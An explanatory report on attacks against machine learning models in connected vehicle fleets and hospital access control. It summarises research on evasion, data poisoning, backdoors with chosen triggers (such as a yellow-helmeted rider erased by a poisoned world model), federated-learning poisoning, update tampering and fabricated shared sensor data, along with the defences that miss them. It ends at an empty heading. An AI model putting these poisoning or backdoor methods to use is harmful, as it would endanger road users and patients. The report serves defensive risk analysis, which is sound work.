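# Compromised machine learning models in connected vehicle fleets and hospital access control: consequences and safety assurance

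## What do these models decide, and what does it mean to compromise one?

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules. To build one that recognises pedestrians, engineers run a training algorithm over many labelled examples, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until the outputs match the labels well enough. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), written for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues explain that the rules inside a trained model are implicit and statistical, and that their complexity gives attackers openings beyond those in ordinary software. Qayyum, Usama and colleagues point out in *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) that training methods assume the data a model receives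 in use will resemble its training data, an assumption that attackers can break.

A compromised model is one whose decisions an attacker can steer through its inputs, its training data, its stored parameters or the software that delivers it. Such a model could do harm in a connected fleet, whose vehicles share software, a control centre or sensor data over a network, and in hospital access control, the systems that decide who may use records, drug cabinets, devices and restricted rooms. A driverless car turns the model's output into motion almost at once, whereas in a hospital the output is usually a score or a match that a fixed rule or a member of staff then acts on.

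### One driving decision

*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the American robotaxi company Waymo, describes what each sensor on its cars does. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplies the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras capture signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. The car treats its detailed map as one more input.

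Software then filters, aligns and merges these measurements. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) calls the next stage perception and inference. Detection registers that something is there, and classification labels it a pedestrian. Tracking links this pedestrian to the one in the previous frames, which gives her direction and speed. Prediction estimates where she will be in the next few seconds. Planning picks a path for the car, here a smooth stop short of the crossing, and control turns the path into steering and braking.

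Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system built mainly from two large components. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and denser numerical summaries. The other predicts what road users will do and generates the car's path. A slower model, built with Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is physically clear, it can signal that the car should take another route.

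Before the car follows a path, a separate onboard layer checks that path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer independent, and it sits outside the model that generates the path. But Waymo also says that the layer is AI-based and that the main model's object list helps make the checking possible. If the pedestrian is missing from that list, the layer may accept a path straight over the crossing as lawful. The layer therefore looks like a good defence against bad plans but a weaker one against bad perception.

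Outside the car, a control centre assigns rides and handles incidents. When the car cannot resolve a situation, it sends a question to human remote assistance staff. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, roughly one for every 43. They do not watch the cars continuously, and the car can reject their advice. Waymo says in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that only a US-based event response team can move a stopped vehicle. Tesla, by contrast, told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for its 2026 report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

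Vehicles receive the model itself from an update server. At Waymo, software flags poor driving in the fleet's logs, and the company generates better alternatives and trains on them. The improved driving model goes out to the cars after simulation and a safety review. Many manufacturers deliver such changes as over-the-air updates, which send new software or a new model to vehicles over a network. An attacker could interfere with the data coming from the vehicles or with the model sent back to them. In some designs, vehicles also combine one another's sensor data, which gives an attacker another route.

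### One access decision

When a nurse requests a patient's record at a shared workstation, authentication checks who she is, by password, badge or face, and authorisation determines whether she may open that record. An audit log then stores the viewer's identity, the action, the time and the record accessed, the four items listed in *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*. Access to a drug cabinet or a restricted door can work the same way.

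Authorisation has traditionally relied on fixed rules, and *Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes the main types. Under role-based control, an administrator decides what a role such as ward nurse may do and then assigns people to it. Attribute-based control checks facts about the user, the resource and the circumstances against a written policy. A hospital might let a nurse open a record only if she is on shift and the patient is on her ward. Hospitals commonly add break-glass access, an emergency override that admits a clinician at once and logs the event for later review.

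Fixed rules give the same answer every time, and an administrator can look up the reason, but they take a lot of work to write and maintain. Nobi and colleagues note that roles multiply as an organisation grows, until some users get permissions they should not have, and that attribute rules need a skilled administrator to choose the attributes and write the policy. Reducing this work is the main argument for using a model.

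The boldest proposal is to let the model grant or refuse access by itself. *Agentic-ZTA* (2026) lists several such experiments, including a deep neural network that learns from data about users and resources, with no written policy. In *LLMAC* (2026), researchers had a large language model allow or deny access and explain why, using scenarios they generated from formal policies. This approach is still mainly confined to research. Nobi and colleagues found a shortage of good datasets from real organisations, so success in these experiments is weak evidence of how such a model would handle a hospital's exceptions, temporary staff and emergencies.

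Hospitals can already buy models that score the risk of a login. Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies* describes how its Entra identity service, which many kinds of organisation use, analyses hundreds of signals at each sign-in to estimate the probability that the request is unauthorised. Microsoft says it uses machine learning to make these estimates. The organisation's own fixed rules then allow the sign-in, ask for further proof or block it. Biometric Update's *Imprivata acquires Verosint to bolster real-time threat detection for access control* reports that Imprivata, which sells access systems to hospitals, bought a company whose risk engine can block or challenge a user. Imprivata has since started selling risk signalling and behavioural analytics (Imprivata, 2026).

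The fact that a product is on sale is weaker evidence than a hospital's use of it. For instance, NHSmail's *Multi-Factor Authentication Conditional Access Service Overview* shows that the British health service's email platform uses Entra's access policies, but describes them as simple if-then statements that require a second proof of identity. A hospital can use such rules without a risk score.

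The best-documented hospital use is software that searches the audit log for suspicious access after the access decision has been made. One large health system can generate 15 million log entries a day from its main record system alone, according to a presentation for HIMSS (2023), a health information technology society. No privacy office could read them all. Becker's Hospital Review reports that NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital worked with the security company Splunk on a platform that uses machine learning to find staff who browse coworkers' records or open unusually many records. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Don't Access That Medical Record If You Don't Have To* (2018) describes an automated monitor that alerts its privacy office, but does not specify how much of the monitor relies on machine learning.

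Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026) describe one such detector in *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*. Their neural network compresses each access event into a few numbers, then rebuilds the event from them. Because it has learned the patterns of normal work, it rebuilds normal events well, and a large error marks an event as unusual. The detector reached an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means catching every bad access with no false alarms. But the logs were synthetic, and Iqbal and colleagues say that tests on real audit logs are rare.

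Vendors' figures need similar care. Bluesight advertises that its *Patient Privacy Monitoring* software is 95% accurate in telling proper from improper access. If that applied to every entry in a log of 15 million a day, the software would misjudge 750,000 accesses daily, so the figure presumably describes something narrower. Whatever its accuracy, the software opens a case for a person to review. Hospitals handle drug theft by staff in much the same way. Sean Gilman of Bluesight told *Anesthesiology News* that software points to concerning activity, and people still have to supply the context and conduct the interviews.

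Hospital access systems can use face recognition at the authentication step. The system stores a template of each employee's face and compares it with a new camera image. Imprivata's *Face authentication and identity verification* offers this through webcams, for logging in to a workstation and for confirming identity again inside the health record. A camera at a pharmacy door could make the same comparison, but the documented hospital products are mainly for workstations. Adoption is probably still low. In Imprivata's own survey, only 7% of healthcare IT leaders said they had fully moved to access without passwords.

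### Four ways to compromise a model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) maintains a common vocabulary for attacks on models and classifies the attacks partly by what the attacker must control. This is the most useful distinction for judging who could carry out an attack.

Evasion means changing a model's input, but not the model itself, so that it decides wrongly. Given a model f and an input x, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that f(x + δ) = t, where t is the answer the attacker wants. The classic version keeps δ as small as possible so that a person won't notice it. Black and white stickers on a road sign have made a sign classifier misread it. The nearest example for hospitals is a pair of printed eyeglass frames that made face recognition systems mistake the wearer for someone else. That experiment was not about hospitals, but a workstation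 that logs staff in by face makes the same kind of comparison.

The attacker must control the input but does not need access to the computer that runs the model. Full knowledge of the model makes the attack easier. Without it, an attacker can sometimes learn enough by sending queries and observing the answers, or can build the attack against a different model and then use it on the target.

A poisoning attack happens at an earlier stage. The attacker corrupts training data so that the trained model behaves wrongly, which requires a way to insert or alter some of that data. A supplier of road images might label stop signs as speed limit signs. In a hospital, the logs used to train a monitor to recognize normal work might include an employee's improper accesses. Both examples are hypothetical, but NIST cites poisoning experiments on healthcare data. The attacker does not always need to control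 the labels, since some poisoning methods use correctly labeled examples.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A sign reader might work perfectly except when a certain yellow square appears on the sign. An access model might decide normally but always grant requests with one unusual combination of attributes. The attacker typically needs to influence the training data or control the training code, and later to present the trigger. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose a backdoor, because the test cases do not contain the trigger. On the street, a backdoor trigger could look identical to an evasion sticker, but the sticker exploits a weakness the attacker found in the model, while the trigger activates one the attacker put there.

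An attacker can also change a model's stored parameters directly, without altering any data. NIST calls this capability "model control" and the attack "model poisoning". It gives most attention to suppliers who deliver a corrupted model and to federated learning, in which many sites train one model by sending updates to a central server. An intruder on a vehicle maker's update server could replace the approved model with an altered one. In a hospital, an intruder could edit a face matcher so that it accepts a stranger's face for a chosen account. Tampering requires write access to the model or a trusted place in the supply chain, either of which is much harder to get than a sticker. There is little public research on this kind of tampering in either sector.

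Evasion has by far the most evidence behind it, at least for vehicles. Gupta and Passerone collect cases in which reflected sunlight made a classifier mistake a 30 km/h sign for an 80 km/h sign, a printed pattern hid pedestrians from an infrared detector, and 3D-printed shapes registered as vehicles on lidar. Most of these experiments show that a detector failed, but not that a car would crash. A car with several sensors and a map can check one bad reading against other information. But Gupta and Passerone also describe an attack that defeats combined camera and lidar systems by keeping the false data consistent across both sensors.

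Dede and colleagues wrote in 2021 that work on attacks against automated driving was still confined to theory, laboratories and controlled environments. NIST now says that researchers have demonstrated attacks on models under real-world conditions. The two statements are compatible, because researchers who put a sticker on a real sign in a real street are still running an experiment.

### Failures that look the same from outside

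A robotaxi may stop in a traffic lane because an attacker fooled its model or because the model made a mistake, and a passer-by cannot tell which. Because failures can have either cause, NIST keeps ordinary inaccuracy out of its catalogue of attacks. Some of the worst known failures involved no attacker, including the one in which a self-driving Uber vehicle hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

The network may also have failed. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that a car that cannot reach remote assistance in time will often enter a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over and stopping. A person may instead have been at fault. Federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The link was working, as far as anyone has shown, and nobody had tampered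 with the model.

In hospitals, a compromised model is most often confused with a stolen password. A thief who logs in with a nurse's credentials gets whatever access the rules allow that nurse, even though every model is working correctly. Iqbal and colleagues point out that insiders who misuse valid credentials often get past traditional security for the same reason. But the theft becomes evasion, an attack on the model, if the thief deliberately shapes the login so that a risk-scoring model rates it as safe.

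Refusals are just as ambiguous. The University of Bath's *Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) notice announced that the university would block high-risk sign-ins outright, and warned that this might lock out some legitimate users, for example when they connect through certain private networks or from unfamiliar places. A hospital with the same setting could lock out a doctor even if no one had attacked the system.

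Investigators can sometimes tell these cases apart afterwards. Comparing the model in use with the approved copy will reveal parameters altered after approval, but not poisoning or a backdoor from training, because the approved copy already contains the fault. Evasion does not change the model, so any trace of it would be in the recorded inputs, if the operator kept them.

The errors themselves fall into a few kinds, and each can arise with or without an attacker.

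| Setting | Error | What happens | A cause with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Missed hazard | The car drives on as if a real person, object or sign were absent | Heavy rain, or a pedestrian half hidden by a van |
| Vehicle | Phantom hazard | The car brakes or swerves for something that is not there | A reflection, or a picture of a person on a poster |
| Vehicle | Needless stop | The car halts although the road is clear | A lost connection to remote assistance |
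| Hospital | Wrongful grant | The system admits someone it should refuse | An outdated role that nobody removed |
| Hospital | Wrongful denial | The system refuses someone it should admit | A clinician signing in from an unfamiliar network |

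## How can one compromise reach a whole vehicle fleet?

Any of the driving errors in the table above can happen in every car in a connected fleet, because the cars all run the same model. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that many units fail together because they share one faulty part. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo reported a software defect that could make its cars drive at speed into freeway construction zones. It estimated that 100% of the 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect. The fleet has since grown, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports two November recalls that each appear to cover all 4,488 Waymo vehicles.

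Nobody attacked these cars. The recalls show how far one fault spreads through shared software and how fast an operator can change every car, but not how hard it would be for an attacker to put a fault there. An attacker could try through the training data, federated learning, the company's model store and build system, the over-the-air update or the control centre. (False messages between vehicles are a separate problem, since they leave the model itself alone.)

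### Training data

An attacker may be able to poison a driving model without breaking into any system. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker works for an outside company that labels driving data. They note that two well-known public driving datasets credit the labelling firm Scale AI, and that a third used Amazon's marketplace for casual online work.

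Staging odd scenes in front of the fleet's cameras would be easier but probably less effective, because the attacker would control what the cars record but not how the company trains the model to respond. Waymo, for example, trains on improved versions of the poor driving it finds in its logs, so a staged scene might enter the training set paired with the correct driving behavior.

The main protections against poisoned data are checks on incoming data and tests of the finished model. Dede and colleagues recommend repeating both throughout a model's life, because its behaviour can change whenever it learns from new data. If poisoned data gets past both, its effects reach every vehicle that receives the next model.

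Two recent experiments suggest that ordinary tests could miss such a compromise. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) put a backdoor in a world model, which predicts the next frames of road video so that a second model can plan the car's path. They trained it on eight-frame clips, in which it saw the first four frames and predicted the last four. In a small share of the clips, they added an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet to the first four frames but left the last four unchanged, so the model learned that this rider disappears and leaves a clear road. They did not change the labels used to teach the second model where to drive.

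The next test used scenes in which the car should slow down or stop for the rider. With 5% of the training clips poisoned, the world model erased the rider and the planner drove on in 86.2% of cases, compared with 12.5% for the same system trained on clean data. With only 2.5% poisoned, the failure rate was still 70%. On normal clips, the poisoned system planned slightly better than the clean one, with an average path error of 33.8 against 37.2, so a developer who tested only normal driving would have seen nothing wrong.

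The backdoor also responded to unintended triggers. A rider in blue set off the same failure 24.6% of the time, and a yellow bicycle 31.4%. A developer who tested many kinds of cyclist might have noticed these failures.

Chen and colleagues used the movement of other cars as the trigger, which would be harder to spot. In one version, the victim car suddenly turns left when two cars pass it at the same moment. They poisoned 10% of the training data for an agent that drives in a simulator. When the trigger appeared, the agent failed to complete its route in 56% to 100% of runs, depending on the manoeuvre and the difficulty of the road. An agent trained on clean data failed in 0% to 23%. Without the trigger, the poisoned agent's overall driving score was at most 8% lower than the clean agent's.

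Chen and colleagues also tried two defences. Smoothing the cars' recorded movements cut failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the backdoor made the victim brake, but it did not stop the left turn at all. With the second defence, which limits how much unusual examples can influence training, the agent still failed every time.

Neither experiment tested a full driving system. Shuai and colleagues scored planned paths from a single front camera and did not measure collisions. Chen and colleagues let each action change what happened next, which is more realistic, but their agent received a summary of its surroundings from the simulator instead of raw sensor data. Even their clean agent failed about a fifth of its runs on the harder roads, a rate no robotaxi company could tolerate. A commercial car has several sensors and a separate check on its path, and either might catch the error.

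The amount of poisoned data also matters. Five or ten per cent of a research dataset is a small amount of data, but the same share of everything a large fleet records would be enormous. An attacker would have a better chance when a company fine-tunes its model on a small set of rare scenes. More poisoned data also makes the attack easier to notice. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025), reflections in the camera image made a model give long, slow answers. Heavier poisoning made the attack more reliable but slightly reduced the model's performance on clean data.

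### Federated learning

In federated learning, each vehicle trains a copy of the model on its own recordings. It sends the server only the changes to the parameters, and the server averages them:

new model = old model + Σ wₖΔₖ

Here Δₖ is the change from vehicle k, and wₖ is the weight given to that change, usually the vehicle's share of all the training examples. The server then sends the new model to every vehicle, so an attacker who starts with a few vehicles could influence all of them. *CARVY-FL* (2026) describes two ways for an attacker to join the training: taking over real participants, or adding fake ones that the server accepts as genuine.

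Averaging alone gives some protection. If 3,000 vehicles have equal weight, each moves the model by only 1/3,000 of the change it sends. The attacker can respond by taking over more vehicles, or by sending changes designed around the server's averaging rule, which *CARVY-FL* calls model replacement. But an abnormally large change stands out, and a server can reject changes that differ too much from the rest.

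Researchers disagree about how many participants an attacker needs. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which used a general image task, one malicious participant in ten relabelled its few relevant images, but the model gave the attacker's preferred answer 0.60% of the time, the same as with no attack. The attack's success depended on the share of the relevant data that the attacker relabelled, not on the number of malicious participants. Backdoors followed a different pattern, and *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that a small, bounded number of participants can plant one.

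*FIDELIS* (2025) describes a defence that kept accuracy above 98% on an image task even when up to 35% of participants were malicious. This is good evidence that the defence stops attacks that make a model inaccurate, but weaker evidence that it stops backdoors, because a backdoored model is also accurate on normal images.

Research on vehicles has found similar results, but for models that detect cyberattacks rather than models that drive. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025), the poisoned shared detector missed more threats as more vehicles were attacked. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes excluding outlying updates, but notes that this fails once the attacker controls too much of the fleet. Waymo, which has today's largest robotaxi fleet, trains its driving model centrally on fleet logs, so this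 route of attack may not exist there.

### The model store and build system

A company keeps its trained models in a store, and a build system packages one with the rest of the car's software. An intruder with write access to either could swap the model. A supplier could too, since companies sometimes start from a model that someone else trained. Dede and colleagues count these pre-trained models as part of the supply chain and want security rules to cover the firms that provide them.

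Hoffnung and Hefetz, cloud security architects at the vehicle security company Cymotive, demonstrated what an intruder could do after getting in. They set up a cloud service that trained an object detector and sent it to a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that stood in for the car. Playing the attacker, they swapped the pedestrian and vehicle labels in the training images, retrained the model and sent it out through the normal update channel. The Raspberry Pi then identified pedestrians as vehicles and vehicles as pedestrians with more than 70% accuracy.

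This demonstration comes from a security vendor and assumes the attacker already has access to the cloud, which is the hardest step. Hoffnung and Hefetz acknowledge that proper security and monitoring of the cloud service would have prevented the attack. A model that confuses every pedestrian with a vehicle would also fail the most basic test before release. A backdoor would be more worrying than swapped labels, because a model with a backdoor could pass that test.

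Access controls, logs and a second person's approval can make an intrusion harder. If they fail, every vehicle that installs the next release is at risk, which for a robotaxi company may be the whole fleet.

### The update and its signature

An attacker might instead try to send cars a false update. The standard protection is a digital signature. The company runs the update through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint of the file, and uses a secret key to compute a signature from that fingerprint. Each car computes the fingerprint of the file it receives and uses a matching public key to check the signature against it. If anyone has changed even one bit of the file, the check fails.

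To get past the signature check, an attacker needs the secret key, a flaw in the car's checking software, or access to the model before the company signs it. A valid signature shows that the company released that exact file, but the check does not test how the model drives. If an attacker poisons the model early and the company signs it unknowingly, it will pass the check in every car.

A genuine release can be faulty. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces a defect in Waymo's driving software to the release of 20 August 2025. The defect lasted eleven weeks, until the release of 5 November. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025), it made cars drive past stopped school buses, and the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. A signature check would not have rejected the software, because it came from Waymo.

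Even a release meant to fix a safety problem may be flawed. Waymo finished distributing its fix for the construction-zone defect on 29 June 2026, but Rivers reports eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. If Waymo's engineers can miss a fault they are looking for, they could plausibly miss one that an attacker has hidden.

Waymo took 13 days to update all the affected vehicles with the June remedy. A malicious update might spread as fast by the same route, although a company that releases updates to a few cars first has a chance to stop it.

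### The control centre

The control centre can affect a whole fleet without changing the model. In April and May 2026, Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving after cars entered construction zones, and the company began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. These restrictions were a safety measure, as NHTSA's recall report describes them, but an attacker with the same authority could presumably lift a restriction and send cars back into a known hazard, or impose one that takes the fleet out of service. This is an inference from how the company manages its cars, and no one has demonstrated it.

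An attacker would need the login of someone with that authority, or control of the software that passes on the instructions. A remote assistant's login would be less useful, since Waymo's cars can reject advice and Tesla's remote drivers must drive slowly. Assistants also deal with individual cars, so an attacker using their tools by hand could not steer thousands of vehicles at once. These limits may loosen as companies rely more on remote help. Waymo's construction-zone remedy, for instance, included giving remote assistance more capability when a car enters such a zone.

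### Many small failures or one large one

A simple calculation shows why shared models change the risk. Suppose a company has 3,000 vehicles, about the size of Waymo's fleet at the school-bus recall, and each vehicle has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of failing for its own reasons. Then the expected number of failures is

3,000 × 365 × 1/10,000 ≈ 110 per year.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that an attacker compromises the shared model and makes every car fail at once. The expected number is

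3,000 × 1/100 = 30 per year.

Both probabilities are invented for the example. On average the compromise causes fewer failures, but the average hides almost everything of interest:

| | Independent faults | Shared-model compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected vehicle failures per year | About 110 | 30 |
| Failures in a typical year | Roughly 90 to 130 | None |
| Worst day in a typical year | About 3 failures | No failures |
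| Worst day in a year with a compromise | About 3 failures | 3,000 failures |

With independent faults, a day with four or more failures comes about once in ten years. A company could plan on that basis for decades and have enough staff for every bad day. Its safety record would be poor evidence of the risk from a shared model, which causes no failures in 99 years out of 100. The averages for the two cases become equal only when the yearly chance of a compromise reaches about 3.7%.

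The example is pessimistic in assuming that every car fails on the same day. That would require a trigger that reaches them all together, such as a date or a command. A trigger such as a yellow helmet would affect only the cars that encountered one. Waymo's school-bus defect was in 3,067 vehicles, but Texas officials cited by Insurance Journal counted at least 19 illegal passes. But failures from a shared fault do cluster when many cars meet the same situation. On 18 May 2026, for example, seven Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

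### AI and the likelihood of an intrusion

The 1% in the example depends partly on how hard it is to break into a company's systems, and AI is making this easier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic initially gave this model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The review distinguishes the skill of finding a flaw in software from the skill of building an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw.

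Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its improvement at finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, but spending on finding flaws had also risen sharply. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

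An intruder targeting a fleet would usually have to do more than exploit one flaw. To reach a build system, they may have to break into an office computer, steal a password and move through several networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. However, the journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The risk has therefore probably grown most for companies and suppliers with weak security. It has grown less for poisoning by a dishonest labelling firm, which already has the data and doesn't need an exploit.

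This evidence doesn't give a yearly probability of a fleet compromise. It is fairly clear that attackers are becoming more capable, and the review, which dates from June 2026, probably understates what they can do now. If the chance in the example rose from 1% to 2%, the expected number of failures would double to 60, while the worst day would still bring 3,000 failures.

Defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws first, which was the purpose of Anthropic's restricted release. Epoch AI concludes that if such abilities become widely available, companies will need to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Robotaxi companies are better placed to do this than most because they own their cars and do not have to wait for customers to install updates, but Waymo still needed six weeks from the May construction-zone incidents to update its last car.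 Waymo spent some of that time finding the cause and preparing the fix. A company that rushes this work to close a security hole has less time to check the new model before sending it to every vehicle.

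## Can false data from one vehicle make others drive dangerously?

False data from another vehicle can also make a driving model decide wrongly. This can happen in collaborative perception, in which vehicles share sensor data to detect objects that one vehicle alone would miss. In simulation, researchers have used false data from one car to make another brake on a clear road and brake late for a real obstacle. Few vehicles on public roads share sensor data yet, so the threat is mostly to systems that companies and governments are still testing.

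Sharing sensor data is most useful where vehicles have a poor view of the road. If a parked van hides a pedestrian from an approaching car, a second car across the junction may see her clearly and can send the first car its sensor measurements.

### What vehicles share

In early fusion, a vehicle sends raw sensor data, usually the cloud of points that its lidar measured. The receiving car merges this cloud with its own and looks for objects. Early fusion keeps the most detail but needs a lot of radio capacity. In intermediate fusion, the vehicle runs the first layers of its neural network and sends their output, a grid of numbers called a feature map. The receiver merges this map with its own and finishes the detection. In late fusion, the vehicle sends finished detections, such as a box that marks a pedestrian's position and size. These messages are small and different makes of car can use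 them, but the receiver cannot examine the sensor data behind them.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, describe all three with one formula:

y = g(f(V), f(A), f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ))

Here V is the receiving car's own sensor data, and A and the Xs are data from other vehicles. f is the processing before a vehicle sends its data, g is the processing after the data arrive, and y is the final list of objects. An attacker who controls vehicle A can carry out an evasion attack by radio, rather than with a sticker, by sending f(A) + δ instead of f(A). The attacker chooses δ so that y contains the error they want.

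Digital signatures do little to prevent a vehicle from sending false data. An attacker who owns or has broken into a registered vehicle can change the data before the vehicle signs them, so the false message carries a valid signature. Signatures cannot stop a model poisoned before the company signs it for the same reason. Secure hardware could in principle confirm that a vehicle ran the proper software on its sensor data, but Zhang, Jin and colleagues consider it hard to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as a chip's timing. Most research therefore tries to catch false data by comparing what different vehicles report about the same place.

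### Fake cars and missing cars

In the 2024 study, one attacker among three to five simulated vehicles tried either to add a fake car at a chosen spot or to remove a real one. The researchers ran 300 scenarios for each goal, with the target always within 30 metres of the victim.

| What the vehicles share | Fake object added | Real object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | 86.0% | 87.3% |
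| Learned features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished detections | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The last row reflects how late fusion works. An attacker can easily add a box to a list, but leaving one out achieves nothing if another vehicle still reports the object. With the other two forms, the attacker's data mix with everyone else's before detection and can outweigh the evidence for a real car. The success criterion was generous, since a fake object counted if the detected box overlapped the target spot at all.

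The team also recorded data from three real cars at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle testing, and used the recordings to emulate drives with Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one scenario, the victim car was turning right on a green light. The attacker made a fake vehicle appear to cross its path in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped the car. In another, the victim car was pulling out of a parking space while a real vehicle approached from behind. The attack hid that vehicle for the first 45 of 50 frames, and Apollo reported a collision in the emulation.

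As a defence, Zhang, Jin and colleagues had each vehicle share a simple map that marks the space around it as free, occupied or unknown. The system raises an alarm if the fused result contains a car where an uncompromised vehicle measured empty road, or nothing where a vehicle measured something solid. Their headline result in simulation was a detection rate of 91.5% with a false alarm rate of 3%, but detection rates for the individual targeted attacks were lower, at 81% to 84%.

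The check fails if no uncompromised vehicle can see the spot. This was rare in the simulated scenarios, because such vehicles covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. On a real road where only one car in twenty can share data, coverage would presumably be much worse. Pedestrians are also a weak point. They produce few lidar points, which made them easier to remove than vehicles. The defence also raised false alarms about 12 percentage points more often when it had to detect fake or missing pedestrians.

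Even so, in the 2024 results, the defender had the advantage wherever several equipped cars were close together. Shifting a real car's reported position by half a metre contradicts very little evidence, far less than inventing a car on an empty stretch of road.

### Small shifts that add up

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that falsifies the position of a vehicle the victim can detect with its own sensors. Suppose a car is driving alongside the victim in the next lane. In each of a few successive frames, the attacker's data shift the car's apparent position towards the victim's lane by no more than half a metre. No single frame looks alarming, but the victim's software tracks objects over time to predict where they will go, and together the small errors look like the start of a lane change.

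A rough calculation shows why this works. Lidar systems typically produce about ten frames a second, so three frames span 0.2 seconds. If the other car's apparent position drifts sideways by 0.5 metres in that time, its apparent sideways speed is

0.5 m ÷ 0.2 s = 2.5 m/s.

A two-second prediction would then place the car 5 metres to the side, well into the victim's lane. Real trackers smooth out sudden movements, and attacks do not hit their target exactly. In the experiments, the average error in the predicted path was typically around 3 to 5 metres.

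The attack uses intermediate fusion, the form of sharing that most current research studies. The attacker's software computes the features a car would produce in the shifted position, then amplifies them so they outweigh the features from uncompromised vehicles. A small neural network makes final corrections. The computation took about 36 milliseconds per frame on a server-grade graphics processor, fast enough to keep up with the lidar.

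Zhang, Zhang and Mao first tested this on recorded drives, where the victim could not react. They counted a case as dangerous if the other car's predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking in common driving software. This happened in 19% to 50% of simulated cases but only 7% to 11% of real-world recordings, depending on the model and on what the attacker knew. The gap is a reason to be careful with all the simulation results.

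They then ran a closed-loop simulation, in which the victim brakes and steers in response to what it detects. When the attacker shifted a car into the victim's lane, the victim braked needlessly in 9 of 12 runs. On average it lost 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. When the attacker instead shifted a stopped vehicle out of the lane, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to under 1.5, and in the worst run to 0.1 seconds, too late to stop.

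The samples are small, so the exact 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 43% to 95% for the needless braking and from 12% to 74% for the late braking. The simulation also included only two vehicles sharing data, the victim and the attacker, so there was no third car whose data might have corrected the detection. The results are solid evidence that the error can affect braking, but a poor basis for estimating how often it would.

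Earlier defences detected fewer than 13% of these attacks when set to raise false alarms in 5% of normal cases, while random guessing would catch 5%. The map of free and occupied space works well against fake cars, but a car shifted by half a metre still covers most of its original space. The defence ignores such small conflicts because ordinary measurement errors cause them all the time. Defences that compare whole feature maps often miss the attack because it changes only about 400 of 140,000 locations, which has little effect on the average.

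Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose a new defence that checks only objects that could affect the victim's next move. If an object's fused position differs from the one the victim's own sensors give, the defence compares the vehicles' features in that small area only. It caught 58% to 84% of attacks in simulated traffic, again at 5% false alarms, and 49% to 53% in real-world recordings. It also flagged all 22 closed-loop runs.

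The defence mainly detects the amplification. In single-frame tests on simulated data, it caught only 9% to 15% of attacks that left the features at normal strength, though those attacks also succeeded less often. Its 5% false alarm rate is also high for a car. An object checked continuously at ten frames a second would trigger a false alarm every two seconds on average. The first two filters should reduce that considerably, but the published detection rates are for the final comparison alone.

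### Making an uncompromised car look guilty

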